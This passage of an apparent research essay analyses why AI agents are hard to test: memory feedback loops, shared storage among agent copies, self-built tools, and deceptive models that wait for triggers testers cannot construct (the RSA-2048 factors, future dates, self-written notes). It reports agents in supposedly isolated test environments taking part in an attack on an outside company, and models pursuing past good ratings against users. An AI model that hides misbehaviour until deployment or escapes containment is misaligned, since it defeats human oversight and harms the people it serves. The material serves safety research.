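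Chen and colleagues planted the false tests themselves, so their results don't show how often an agent's own actions lead to faulty feedback. Shao and colleagues describe one way this could happen when the feedback comes from people. A customer service agent gives refunds, the customers leave good ratings, and the agent stores the refunds and ratings in its memory. It then starts offering refunds that nobody has asked for, which may lead to more good ratings. A tester would have to know how customers respond to refunds, as well as how the agent responds to ratings, to set limits on what this agent will read in its memory.

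To test the second half of this loop, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time chose actions that had earned good feedback before but now worked against the user or the organisation. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote these records by hand for better control, but they report similar results from simulated conversations in which the agent built up its own record.

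### Copies that share storage

Some systems deliberately give agents shared storage. In *CORAL* (2026), several agents work on the same problem and exchange notes and skills through a common directory. Four agents made 663 attempts at one engineering task. Agents may also share a cache or folder that nobody intended as a way to communicate.

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would use such a store without knowing that others could write to it. Each trial involved four agents with short arithmetic tasks. One agent might have to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the result by a number it did not have. A second agent could find the missing number, 39, by adding the digits of 659838, but it needed the first agent's 34. The other two agents had unrelated tasks. The instructions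 described the store only as a place for saving intermediate work and did not mention other agents. They also included the line "check your workspace again before submitting".

Two researchers built the experiment separately and ran each condition 50 times. For GPT-6 Astra, the number of trials in which both agents gave the right answer (1,326 in this example) was:

| Condition | First version | Second version |
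|---|---|---|
| Shared store, with the instruction to check again | 49 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Private stores, with the instruction to check again | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Shared store, without the instruction to check again | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Every agent that needed a partner's result checked the store at the start, when it was still empty. Without the instruction, none of the GPT-6 Astra agents checked again after their partners had written something. This one-sentence instruction in the prompt therefore largely determined whether the agents received each other's results.

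A model's behaviour among its own copies may not show how it would behave alongside other models. In the first version of the main experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash agents that needed a partner's result never wrote to the shared store in 100 trials, so their partners found nothing there. When the researchers put the missing numbers in the store themselves, these agents used them and succeeded in all 50 trials of both versions. A tester who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that this model ignores what other agents write.

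Agents can also mistake another agent's writing for their own. In a variant with different wording, GPT-5 nano agents read entries by other agents 76 times. In 61 of these cases, the reader had earlier saved an entry under the same name, and another agent had since replaced it. The store did not show who had written an entry, so an agent looking for its own note could get another agent's with no sign of the change.

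The tasks were small arithmetic problems that suggested obvious names for the entries. Abrahamsson and colleagues do not claim that the agents meant to communicate, but the results show that testing one agent with a private store can miss inputs it will receive once the store is shared.

Sharing also spreads rare errors much more widely. Suppose each session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a misleading note, and 1,000 copies of the assistant each run ten sessions a day. If every copy has its own notes file, each file has about a 0.1% chance of gaining a misleading note on a given day. If all the copies share one file, that chance is about 63%, assuming the sessions are independent.

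The order of events also matters. Two copies of an agent that take ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways. A copy that opens the file just before a note appears has a different history from one that opens it just after. When agents share storage, a situation is reachable if some order of their possible actions can produce it.

If the copies run on the same model, its policy appears twice in the probability of a history. It determines the actions of the copy under test, and it also determines part of the environment model μ, because other copies write some of that copy's inputs. Retraining the model therefore changes the environment, so a developer can't combine the new policy with the old environment model.

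The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) concludes that checking each agent separately is not enough when shared memory can carry compromised data between them. In *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), an evaluator's preference for long answers affected later agents through stored records, but a bias towards authority did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs.

### Tools that create new inputs

The five sources also do not give a fixed list of what an agent can observe. Suppose the office assistant can't read scanned invoices, so it writes a script that extracts the account number from a scan. Its history can now contain numbers the script misread, such as a 3 in place of an 8. The developer could not have sampled these outputs before deployment, because the script did not exist yet.

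This does not enlarge the channel set, since the script's output is still text that has to fit in the context. But it makes the environment model difficult to complete, because an assistant that can run commands can run any program it is able to write, and a complete model would have to predict the output of all of them. A developer who models only the tools available on the first day leaves out much of the world set.

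When an agent installs a tool, it brings in code that somebody else wrote and may later update. Shao and colleagues report that agents built on leading models of 2025 created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in more than 76% of cases, and that these agents failed to recognise and reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93% of the time. A tool can outlast the session that produced it, and a script that is safe for one job may leak private data when an agent reuses it for another. Unless the developer restricts which tools the assistant may add, the tester has to revise her environment model every time it adds one.

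### No fixed boundary between agent and world

The formula for the probability of a history assigns every factor to either the agent or its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this assumption with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into images. Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kinds of parts, and it may contain copies of her. They argue that an agent in her position has no well-defined input and output channels.

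The office assistant is somewhere between the two. Everything it observes reaches it as text in its context, which is a clearer channel than Emmy has. But it can change the files and tools that the text comes from, and copies of it may be writing to them too. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent with a copy controls either its own action or both its own and the copy's, depending on where one draws the boundary around the agent. A tester similarly has to choose whether to test one assistant or the whole group.

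Their survey is mainly about how such an agent should reason, which is a harder problem than the tester's, because the tester stands outside the system and can draw the boundary wherever is convenient. But the agent can still act beyond that boundary. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated took part in an attack on the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

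The tester can count the notes file as part of the agent, which then changes whenever it writes a note even though its weights stay the same, or as part of the environment, in which case the agent stays the same and its inputs change. Both descriptions give the same probabilities. But if she omits the file from her list of inputs because it belongs to the agent, and then tests the agent with only its weights and instructions, she leaves it out of both and will never test how the assistant acts on what it has written.

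## Situations that occur in use but cannot be constructed in tests

The office assistant's notes file is hard to test because nobody knows in advance what it will contain. Other inputs are hard to test because a tester may have no way to produce them, even when the tester knows exactly which ones would make an agent misbehave.

### Checking a trigger and producing one

Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is quicker than finding those factors from 8,051, and the difference becomes enormous for large numbers. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that a security company published as a challenge. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly, but as of 2025 nobody was known to have found the correct pair.

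Paul Christiano used the number RSA-2048 to show how adversarial training can fail, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* builds on his example. Suppose a model behaves acceptably unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. To find this failure by searching for inputs, a tester would have to factor the number. Guessing won't help, since there are roughly 10^305 primes of the right length. But somebody will probably publish the factors one day, and any copy of the model that reads them will misbehave.

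An input containing the factors belongs to the channel set because it is a short string of digits. It also belongs to the world set if there is any chance that someone will publish the factors while the model is in use. A reachable-input guarantee therefore has to cover it. None of the five sets of histories depends on what a tester can build today, so a situation can be reachable, and even likely, without appearing in any test.

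Hubinger is mainly concerned with deceptive models, which behave well in training to pursue some other goal after deployment. Such a model needs a way to tell training from deployment, and the factors of RSA-2048 are good evidence of deployment because no tester could have supplied them. Any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy would serve the same purpose. Another of his examples is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. A tester can show that the factors exist, since mathematicians know that RSA-2048 isn't prime, but she can't show that a proof of the hypothesis exists.

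A date is a simpler trigger. A model trained on web text could learn that later dates mean deployment, and misbehave only when the year in its input is 2030. If it checks only the date, the tester can find the failure by typing "2030". But if it also checks whether prices, software versions and recent news fit the date, the tester has to invent convincing ones for 2030, and any mistake could reveal the test.

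### Triggers the agent can bring about

An agent can also produce a trigger itself, although the factors of RSA-2048 have to come from somebody else. Suppose the office assistant breaks the payment rule only after reading a particular string of forty characters, which its weights encode but nobody has found. A supplier would almost certainly never send this string by accident. But if the assistant writes it into its notes file in one session out of a million, a later session can read it. Ten thousand firms each running ten sessions a day would produce such a note about once every ten days.

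In the formula for the probability of a history, the factor that makes this trigger likely comes from the policy π, not the environment μ, so a tester could not learn about it by studying the suppliers' mail.

An agent can also create evidence that is hard to fake. For example, it might post a question on a public forum and look a week later for answers from strangers. To stage this in a test, the tester would have to write the strangers' replies, their earlier posts and any other page the agent might use to check that the strangers are real.

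An agent can trigger a change in its own behavior without planning to. For example, an assistant that becomes unreliable when its notes exceed a few hundred pages can cause the change just by taking notes. A tester can give it a long file, but the file won't contain what the assistant would have written unless she runs the assistant for months.

### Describing a situation instead of building it

Christiano proposes getting around this problem by letting the adversary describe a situation without constructing it. He calls the description a pseudo-input. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. An overseer then examines the model and judges whether it would behave acceptably on inputs that fit the description. In Hubinger's version, the overseer is an amplified form of the model, such as a person who can consult the model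 while answering. The method is called relaxed adversarial training because it makes the adversary's task easier.

Christiano sets two conditions for these descriptions. It must remain easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the model misbehaves, if one exists. The description "an input that would make the assistant pay a thief" violates the first condition. Some bizarre string would probably make any assistant pay, so no assistant could pass.

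Hubinger suggests admitting very general descriptions but weighting each one by how likely it is to apply in deployment. If α is a description and *x* comes from the deployment distribution, his approximation is

P(*M* fails on *x*) ≈ max over α of P(α fits *x*) · P(*M* fails on *x* | α fits *x*)

The adversary looks for the description with the largest product, and the model is trained to reduce it. A bizarre string no longer disqualifies every model, because the first factor in its product is tiny.

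Each product is the chance that an input both fits the description and makes the model fail, so it can't exceed the total chance of failure. It equals that total if a single description covers every failure. If the model has 100 unrelated triggers, each with a probability of one in a million, the largest product for any one trigger is one in a million, while the true chance of failure is about one in 10,000. To reach the true figure, the adversary would need a description broad enough to cover all 100 triggers.

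The weighting also makes training less responsive to rare but important triggers. Suppose the overseer thinks that one input in a billion will contain the factors of RSA-2048 and is 90% sure that the model would then misbehave. The product of these probabilities is 0.0000000009, which would hardly affect training, even though the ten thousand firms would process about 365 million inputs in a year. The average also leaves out timing. No input will contain the factors until somebody publishes them, but many inputs might on the day of publication, so many copies of the model could fail together.

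To use the formula, the overseer needs accurate probabilities for inputs it can't sample. Hubinger argues that this may still be feasible. A condition the model cannot test for should not affect its behaviour, so the overseer only has to consider conditions the model can recognise. Since the overseer is built from the model, it should know about those conditions too. He also warns that teaching the overseer more about how deployment differs from training may teach the model the same thing, which would help a deceptive model choose when to misbehave.

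### Weights that depend on the model under test

An agent's policy helps determine its inputs, so it also affects how likely each description is to apply. In the earlier invoice example, the description "a supplier's reply with forged bank details" applied in 1.8% of cases if the assistant usually wrote to the supplier and in 0.2% if it rarely did. If the assistant pays the thief in half of the cases where a forged reply arrives, it does so in 0.9% of all cases under the first policy and 0.1% under the second.

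Training can reduce the product from 0.9% to 0.1% just by making the assistant write to suppliers less often. This makes the firm safer, but the assistant is still as easy to fool as before. If suppliers later start sending new bank details without being asked, thieves can imitate them, and the risk will rise again even though the weights haven't changed.

The overseer also has to choose which model's deployment to predict. If it chooses the model that training will eventually produce, its predictions influence training and therefore the model, which changes the correct predictions. For instance, training might remove a failure that the overseer rates as likely. Once the failure is unlikely, training stops working against it, and it may return. Repeated retraining creates the same kind of loop, which might not stabilize.

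The overseer can break the loop by asking what would happen if the present model went into use today. But to estimate how often this assistant will meet forged replies, the overseer still has to predict the behaviour it is supposed to be checking.

### Estimating a failure without an example

ARC, the Alignment Research Center, works on a theoretical approach to alignment that Christiano began. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, even if nobody can find an input that causes one. The quantity is

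P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1), where *x* is drawn from *D*

*M*(*x*) is the action the model suggests for input *x*, and *D* is a stated distribution of inputs. *C* is a catastrophe detector, like the one in Ziegler's work, that takes too many resources to run on every action when the model is in use.

The estimate comes from the network's internal structure. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when an action is extreme in 20 particular respects at once, and analysis shows that the model has an internal feature responsible for each. If each feature is active on one input in 100 and they are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. No practical amount of sampling would reveal an event this rare, but the calculation does not require an example.

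One of ARC's methods follows the distribution of inputs through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it replaces the true distribution of internal values with a simpler one, such as a multidimensional bell curve. The resulting estimates can be badly wrong when two layers compute the same thing. If one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no value and the next recomputes it and compares the two, the values always agree, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips gives a 50% chance of agreement.

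ARC does not need very accurate estimates for its main purpose of telling deceptive models from benign ones. A benign model would almost never arrive at a complicated catastrophic plan by chance. A deceptive model would sometimes mistake a test for real use, and even if this happened very rarely, the estimated probability of such a plan would be far higher than for a benign model.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports a first experiment in estimating how often small language models, with one, two or four layers, would output a particular token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling, which samples more of the inputs that favour the token and then corrects for that bias, gave the best estimates. Methods that extrapolated from the model's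 internal values on ordinary inputs did worse, but better than plain sampling.

Importance sampling can't detect the RSA-2048 trigger because it has to find at least one input that produces the behaviour. Another approach might work, and ARC illustrates why with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit summary. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of that hash's probability, one in 2^256. The inputs in the experiment were unlike an agent's history, because every token was independent of the others, and the behaviour was a single token. ARC notes that the behaviours people worry about are more likely to involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world.

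### Choosing the distribution of inputs

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the chosen distribution *D*. ARC accepts in an appendix that an estimate for one distribution may be of very little use for predicting what happens in practice, and offers two rough ideas for addressing this. A developer could add noise to the training inputs, which spreads the distribution over more situations. The developer could also treat a red team, a group that tries to make the model fail, as a random process that produces inputs, and estimate the chance that the team would ever succeed.

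With enough noise, *D* includes every possible input, including the factors of RSA-2048, but a random string of the right length contains them with probability less than 10^−300. The estimate could therefore be correct and still too small to distinguish the dangerous model from a harmless one.

ARC acknowledges these ideas would not catch every deceptive model. A model might expect to meet a particular input that the red team doesn't know about or can't produce. ARC suggests the model could choose a cryptographic puzzle it expects someone to solve, or predict the future from obscure principles of sociology. ARC hopes to detect such a model by understanding the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. If the model knows it will meet a dangerous input, the estimate should include that knowledge.

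This standard is demanding when applied to an agent, because the agent's information about its future inputs includes its own planned actions. The assistant with the forty-character trigger may have no special information about suppliers or banks, but its weights determine when it will write the string. An estimator would have to work out from the weights when that will happen. In one respect this is easier than predicting when somebody will factor RSA-2048, because the information is inside the system under study.

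### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher who worked on the programme, criticises it in *Low Probability Estimation*. He supposes that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three occurring together is (2/10,000)³, or about eight in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on the prompts people write, so analysing the model may not reveal it.

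According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the weights represent a correlation between unkindness and untruth, ARC's methods should find it. Otherwise, the model can't exploit it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for a model that deliberately waits for an opportunity, but thinks it leaves ordinary failures unaddressed, because a model that sometimes behaves erratically usually doesn't know how often people will provoke it. An agent's own conduct may also affect the correlation, for example if it sends rude messages and receives rude, inaccurate replies.

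Matolcsi asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words that end in a threat to kill the user. He doubts that anyone could estimate this reliably, because so many unlikely stories lead to that ending. If the model can search the web, the estimate is harder still, because it has to include what the search will return. ARC again replies that it needs only the information the model has, not precise probabilities.

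Matolcsi questions what this standard means. He says he spent a year at ARC trying to understand one version, which refers to what the training process "knows", and still can't explain it. Another version is clearer. A model that plans to misbehave has some estimate, perhaps only implicit, of how likely its trigger is, and the overseer should extract that estimate. But he sees this as the older problem of finding out what a model believes when it conceals those beliefs. Following distributions through the network would not obviously help, because the relevant information lies in the one moment when the model makes its plan.

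Matolcsi also returns to RSA-2048. Any distribution a developer can construct gives its factors an astronomically low probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be astronomically low. Training against that estimate would have no noticeable effect on the model. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but he knows of no proposed solution.

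He is more optimistic about using rough estimates as a training signal, without treating them as real probabilities. He also mentions mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check during use whether an output looks good for the usual reasons. It could respond when the factors arise, so the tester would not have to construct them. In 2026, however, ARC reported in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had yet turned this idea into a precise conjecture and that it was mostly on hold.

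The same post reports progress on the estimation problem. For one simple type of network with random inputs, ARC now has a method that is more efficient than sampling, on average over random weights. Trained models have structure that random weights lack, and ARC says it does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to account for it.

### When the model writes its own data

ARC's 2026 post, which its author presents as his own view of the agenda, also covers real-world inputs. A developer can't work out from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help, and so has to learn this from samples. Relying on samples seems to conflict with ARC's general rule of never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

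The post argues that developers should treat the model and the world differently, because training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nature is not optimised for either. A developer can therefore learn about nature from samples, provided that she analyses the model's internal workings. A footnote makes an exception, "modulo fears of data poisoning", for the possibility that someone plants misleading data.

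Sampling is a reasonable way to learn about inputs that the agent has not influenced. Nobody, for instance, changes a tax rate on a government website to mislead a tester. The assistant's notes are different, because the model's weights produced them. If the tester reads the notes from 10,000 trial sessions, finds nothing alarming and expects future notes to be similar, she is assuming that the model's unseen outputs resemble the ones she has seen, which ARC's rule forbids. If the assistant writes its forty-character trigger in one session out of a million, there is a 99% chance that none of her 10,000 sessions contains it.

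Data poisoning usually means that an outsider has tampered with the data, but here the suspect data comes from the agent being tested. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because training has shaped its notes along with its other outputs, whatever its reason for writing a particular note.

A tester can collect in advance only some of the replies an AI assistant will get from people. Suppose the assistant sends questions to suppliers. The tester can sample their answers to a given question, because the suppliers haven't been trained to look good to her. But the assistant chooses which questions to send. If it first asks an unusual question next month, this month's samples will contain no answers to it.

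A developer might be able to repair the premise by separating the factors in the formula for the probability of a history, learning the environment's factors, μ, from samples and obtaining the policy's factors, π, by analysing the weights. Nature would then include how people respond to each message but not which messages the agent chooses. The environment model would have to cover actions the agent has not yet taken, and the estimator would have to track probabilities through a whole run in which each output becomes part of the next input. ARC's published experiment did neither, and ARC says in the 2026 post that it has spent very little time on real-world distributions.

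The post does describe a similar problem in choosing what to reward. An AI system might influence a user to judge the world favourably, or tamper with the cameras that record it, without making anything better. The post therefore treats judgements and camera images as data that the system could corrupt. A developer has to treat the inputs to her estimate with the same caution.

### Making tests and use look the same

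A developer can also prevent the agent from telling whether it is in a test, instead of trying to reproduce every situation that might occur in use. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses this idea with game theory. In its model, a developer faces an AI system that may be aligned or misaligned. She can give it *N* tests that look exactly like the real task, and she erases its memory after each one.

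A misaligned system gains *R* if it takes the bad action in real use, loses 1 if it takes the good action there, and gets 0 if the developer never deploys it. If it could recognise tests, it would pass them all and then misbehave. Without memory or clues, it has to choose the good action with the same probability *p* every time. If the developer deploys only systems that pass every test, its expected gain is

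*p*^*N* · [(1 − *p*)*R* − *p*]

The first factor is the chance of passing, and the second is the average gain once deployed. The best choice for the misaligned system is

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) · *R*/(*R* + 1)

Since *p* is always below 1, the system sometimes fails a test. Its chance of passing all of them is:

| Gain from misbehaving, *R* | 1 test | 10 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.04% | practically 0 |
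| 9 | 45% | 13% | 0.001% |
| 99 | 49.5% | 35% | 14% |

More tests always help, but a system with more to gain is more patient, so the developer needs more of them. At *R* = 99, she needs about 1,000 tests to bring the chance down to 0.002%. A misaligned system that passes will still sometimes take the good action in use, because it can't tell that the tests are over.

Chen and colleagues also consider a system that receives clues about whether it is in a test. The developer can still catch it with enough tests, provided that every clue appears in tests with at least some fixed probability. The factors of RSA-2048 violate this condition because the developer can't put them in any test. A misaligned system could take the good action unless the factors appear, and then take the bad one. Limiting an agent's memory therefore does not protect against triggers that testers cannot construct, unless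 the developer also keeps those triggers out of the agent's inputs during use.

That would remove much of what makes the office assistant useful. It could not search the web, where it might find the factors or learn the date. Without the date, it could not tell which invoices are overdue. It could not keep its notes file, so it would have to ask the finance manager about Brandt's new account every time. It also could not read suppliers' replies to its earlier messages, because they would show that it had acted before. In return, each session of the ten-invoice task would again have only six possible histories.

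Chen and colleagues write that testers must be able to simulate a suitable task and judge the results, and that the task must have real consequences only in deployment. They suspect that valuable tasks that involve long-term planning are often the hardest to simulate and judge. They add that running a system repeatedly with altered memories might be unethical if AI systems turn out to have welfare.

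A less drastic version would let the agent keep part of its memory. Chen and colleagues mention running an agent normally for a while, pausing it and starting several copies from that point. The assistant could work with its notes for a month, and then the developer could test some copies while another continued the real job. All the copies would have the same genuine notes, so the developer would not have to invent any. But she could not copy the bank or the suppliers, so she would have to simulate every reply after the pause. The longer a test ran, the more chances the assistant would have to notice that the replies were simulated.

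## Whether reachability can be defined without assuming safety

A developer who can't reproduce every situation in a test may instead try to show that some situations will never arise. But if she leaves out forged bank details because the assistant never asks suppliers for details by mail, she relies on the good behaviour that the guarantee was supposed to establish. Spelled out, the objection is:

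1. A safety guarantee covers the situations the agent can reach.
2. Those situations depend on what the agent does.
3. To leave a situation out, the developer has to know that the agent won't do what leads to it.
4. To know that, she needs a guarantee about the agent's behaviour.
5. A guarantee that covers only a narrow set of situations therefore assumes another guarantee of the same kind.

The policy set is as well defined for a dangerous agent as for a safe one, so the definition of a reachable situation does not cause this problem. The problem is that the developer has no justified claim about which histories the set leaves out. She could do without one by covering every history the world allows, but then the agent would have to behave well even in histories where it has already emptied the firm's account.

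### The first violation

Step 4 requires more than the developer needs. An agent that breaks a rule must break it for a first time, and until then it has kept the rule. The developer therefore only has to check what the agent does after histories in which it has kept the rule.

Suppose the rule specifies which actions it forbids after each history. A history is safe so far if it contains no action that the rule forbade when the agent took it.

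*Theorem.* Suppose that, after every safe-so-far history that the environment allows, the policy gives probability zero to every forbidden action. Then every history the policy can produce in that environment is safe so far.

*Proof.* Suppose the policy could produce a history that contains a forbidden action. Let *a* be the earliest such action, and let *h* be the history before it. Then *h* contains no forbidden action. The environment also allows *h*, because every factor in the probability of *h* is also a factor in the probability of the full history, which is not zero. The theorem's condition therefore applies to *h*, so π(*a* | *h*) = 0. But π(*a* | *h*) is also a factor in the probability of the full history, so the policy could not have produced that history.

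The argument is not circular, because the histories to check depend on the rule and the environment model but not on the policy. However, there may be very many of these histories. Suppose the firm forbids the assistant to write to suppliers about missing bank details. In the ten-invoice example, this leaves the 4^10 = 1,048,576 histories in the class set, which contain 349,525 points at which the assistant has to choose an action. The version of the assistant that searches the drive and asks the manager after an empty reply can reach only 1,023 of those points, so the developer checks about 340 times as many choices as this assistant could face. With a hundred invoices, there would be about 10^60 safe-so-far histories.

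She can shrink the set by adding rules unrelated to harm. Suppose she guesses that the assistant asks the manager right after an empty reply and searches the drive in every other case. If she treats any other action as forbidden, only the 1,023 choices remain, and the assistant passes the check on all of them. If her guess is wrong, the check fails at one of these choices, so she may lose time but won't get a false guarantee.

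This also deals with the forged bank details. The developer can add the rule that the assistant never asks for details by mail, and leave out every history that follows such a request. She then has to check the rule on every remaining history, so the good behaviour that narrows the set is part of what she proves. A condition like this, which holds at the start and which every permitted step preserves, is called an invariant. Hubinger's argument that oversight has to work only on the models training might pass through has the same structure.

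The theorem identifies which choices to check but gives no method for checking them. For example, a history that contains the factors of RSA-2048 can be safe so far, but no tester can construct it. The check can also reject an agent that would never do harm, because the agent might misbehave only after a harmless action that it never takes. The developer then has to find a further rule that excludes that action.

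### The same argument with probabilities

Sampling gives every action a nonzero probability, so a language model usually fails the theorem's condition at the first step. Software outside the model could block the action, but the guarantee would then come from the software. To get a guarantee about the model itself, the developer needs a bound on probabilities.

Let δ be an upper bound on the chance that the agent breaks the rule at any given step, if it has kept the rule until then. A run of *T* steps with any violation has exactly one first violation, so the chance of a violation is the sum, over all steps *t* from 1 to *T*, of

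P(safe before step *t*) · P(violation at step *t* | safe before step *t*)

The first factor is at most 1 and the second is at most δ. Adding *T* such terms gives

P(violation within *T* steps) ≤ *T*δ

If δ is one in a million, the chance of a violation in 1,000 steps is at most 0.1%, whether or not the steps are independent. At a million steps, the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative.

The developer can use a δ that holds after every safe-so-far history the environment allows. This is demanding because a single bad history among the million would raise δ. The proof requires only that, at each step, δ bound the average chance of a violation over the safe-so-far histories this agent produces, weighted by how often it produces them.

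An average failure rate measured on someone else's histories may be far too low for the agent's own. Suppose the firm's bookkeeper always phones suppliers, and the assistant breaks the payment rule once in a million steps when it continues her records. When it works alone, it sometimes emails suppliers instead, and 1% of its steps follow such an email. At those steps it faces forged replies and breaks the rule once in a hundred steps. Its average rate is then about one in 10,000, so the bound on its chance of breaking the rule within 1,000 steps is about 10%, not the 0.1% calculated from the bookkeeper's records.

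Ross and Bagnell could use an error rate measured in the expert's situations because they were bounding the chance of a first departure from the expert. But an agent can depart from the bookkeeper's habits without breaking any safety rule, then continue safely for a long time in situations her records don't contain. Its first violation can happen in one of those situations, and the error rate on her records gives no information about such a violation.

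Retraining can invalidate δ for the same reason. If 5% of the new version's steps follow an email, the bound for 1,000 steps rises to about 50%.

### Two programs that rely on each other

The environment may also behave well only as long as the agent does. Suppose another program keeps the firm's list of approved accounts. The assistant pays only genuine accounts as long as the list contains only genuine accounts. The list program treats a payment that drew no complaint as evidence that the account is genuine, so it adds only genuine accounts as long as the assistant has paid only genuine ones. The firm wants to conclude that no thief's account ever appears on the list or receives money.

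Specifications like these are called assume-guarantee specifications. Each has an assumption *E* about the environment and a guarantee *M* about the program. Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition*, call the reasoning that combines two of them "obviously (and intriguingly) circular", but show that it is sound under certain conditions. Much depends on how the specification relates *M* to *E* in time:

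| Specification | When *M* can fail without violating it |
|---|---|
| If *E* holds throughout the run, so does *M* | At any time, if *E* also fails at some time, even later |
| *M* holds for as long as *E* does | At the same step as *E*, or later |
| *M* holds for at least one step longer than *E* | Only after *E* has failed |

Misra and Chandy proposed the last version in 1981. Jonsson and Tsay describe it in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic* as requiring a system to keep its guarantee up to the current state if its environment has respected the assumption up to the preceding state. The guarantee must also hold in the initial state, which has no preceding state.

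If both programs meet this version, neither guarantee can ever fail. Suppose one did, and consider the first step at which either failed. Both guarantees held before that step, so both assumptions did too. Each specification then requires its guarantee to hold for one more step, so neither could have failed there. Without the extra step, a thief's account could appear on the list and receive a payment at the same moment without either program violating its specification.

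Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, argue that the weakest version in the table allows the same programs as the strongest, because a program could use the extra freedom only by predicting that its environment would fail later, and it can't predict what it doesn't control. But an AI agent may have some control over its environment. If the assistant can edit the list, it can pay a thief on Monday and add a false entry on Tuesday. The statement "if the list stays accurate, every payment is genuine" is then true of the whole run, because the list did not stay accurate. Abadi and Plotkin's theorem excludes this case by requiring that a process's own steps can't break the assumption it relies on.

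The one-step delay also keeps the first-violation theorem from being circular. The theorem requires that the agent keep the rule at the next step if it has kept it so far, and any agent that will ever break the rule fails this condition. Without the delay, the condition would be that the agent is safe if it is safe, which is true of every agent. This is why Abadi and Plotkin note that their principle fails if the two guarantees are the same guarantee for the same process.

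### Failures that have no first moment

The argument about the two programs works only if there is a first step at which something goes wrong, and some failures have no such step. Abadi and Lamport demonstrate this with two processes, each of which keeps copying the other's variable into its own. Both variables start at 0. If each process guarantees that its variable is always 0, assuming the same of the other, both guarantees hold. If each instead guarantees that its variable will eventually be 1, again assuming the same of the other, each process still meets its specification, because it would copy a 1 if one appeared. But both variables stay at 0 forever. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission" and note that they don't happen at any particular instant.

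Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give the standard definitions. A property is a set of permitted runs. It is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. For example, "the assistant never pays an unapproved account" is a safety property. A property is a liveness property if every finite history has some continuation that satisfies it. "The assistant eventually pays every approved invoice" is a liveness property, because however long an invoice has waited, the assistant could still pay it later. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. The requirement to pay all approved invoices and nothing else, for instance, combines these two rules.

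Safety in this technical sense is narrower than safety in everyday use, since a liveness failure can also do harm. Safety proofs rely on invariants, while a liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever, such as the number of invoices ahead of a given one in the queue. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) presents an early method for networks that exchange messages. It similarly proves safety by induction on the number of messages, and liveness by techniques like those for proving that a program stops.

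First-violation induction therefore works only for safety properties. A developer can often replace a liveness property with a safety property by setting a deadline. If the assistant has to pay each approved invoice within 30 days, an invoice still unpaid on day 31 is a violation with a definite date.

### Harm built from harmless actions

Suppose the manager must sign off on paying any supplier more than 10,000 euros in a month. The assistant pays one supplier 2,000 euros six times that month without asking her. Each payment looks fine on its own, but the sixth brings the total to 12,000. The theorem covers this case because the rule can depend on the whole history and forbid the sixth payment after the other five. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties* has a similar example in which two servers take turns going offline. At least one is online at every moment, so no single state is bad, but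 the sequence breaks the requirement that the same server stay online throughout.

The rule has to apply to a record that contains all six payments. If the assistant makes each payment in a new session with no notes, or if six copies make one each, then each session's history, taken alone, is safe so far, so the developer has to apply the rule to the history of the whole system.

A violation can also occur at a moment when the agent does nothing. Suppose the firm has 10,000 euros, the tax office will collect 6,000 on Friday, and the assistant pays an invoice for 5,000 on Wednesday. The tax debit overdraws the account on Friday, when the assistant can no longer prevent it. Abadi and Plotkin's theorem does not cover a rule against overdrafts, because it requires that only a process's own steps can break its guarantee. The developer could instead forbid payments that leave less in the account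 than the debits already scheduled, which would rule out Wednesday's payment.

She can find this rule because she knows about the tax bill. A similar rule is harder to find for an assistant that gains access to one more system each week, always for a good reason, until it could make payments without approval. Somebody has to decide which of these steps to forbid, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

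### Failures to act

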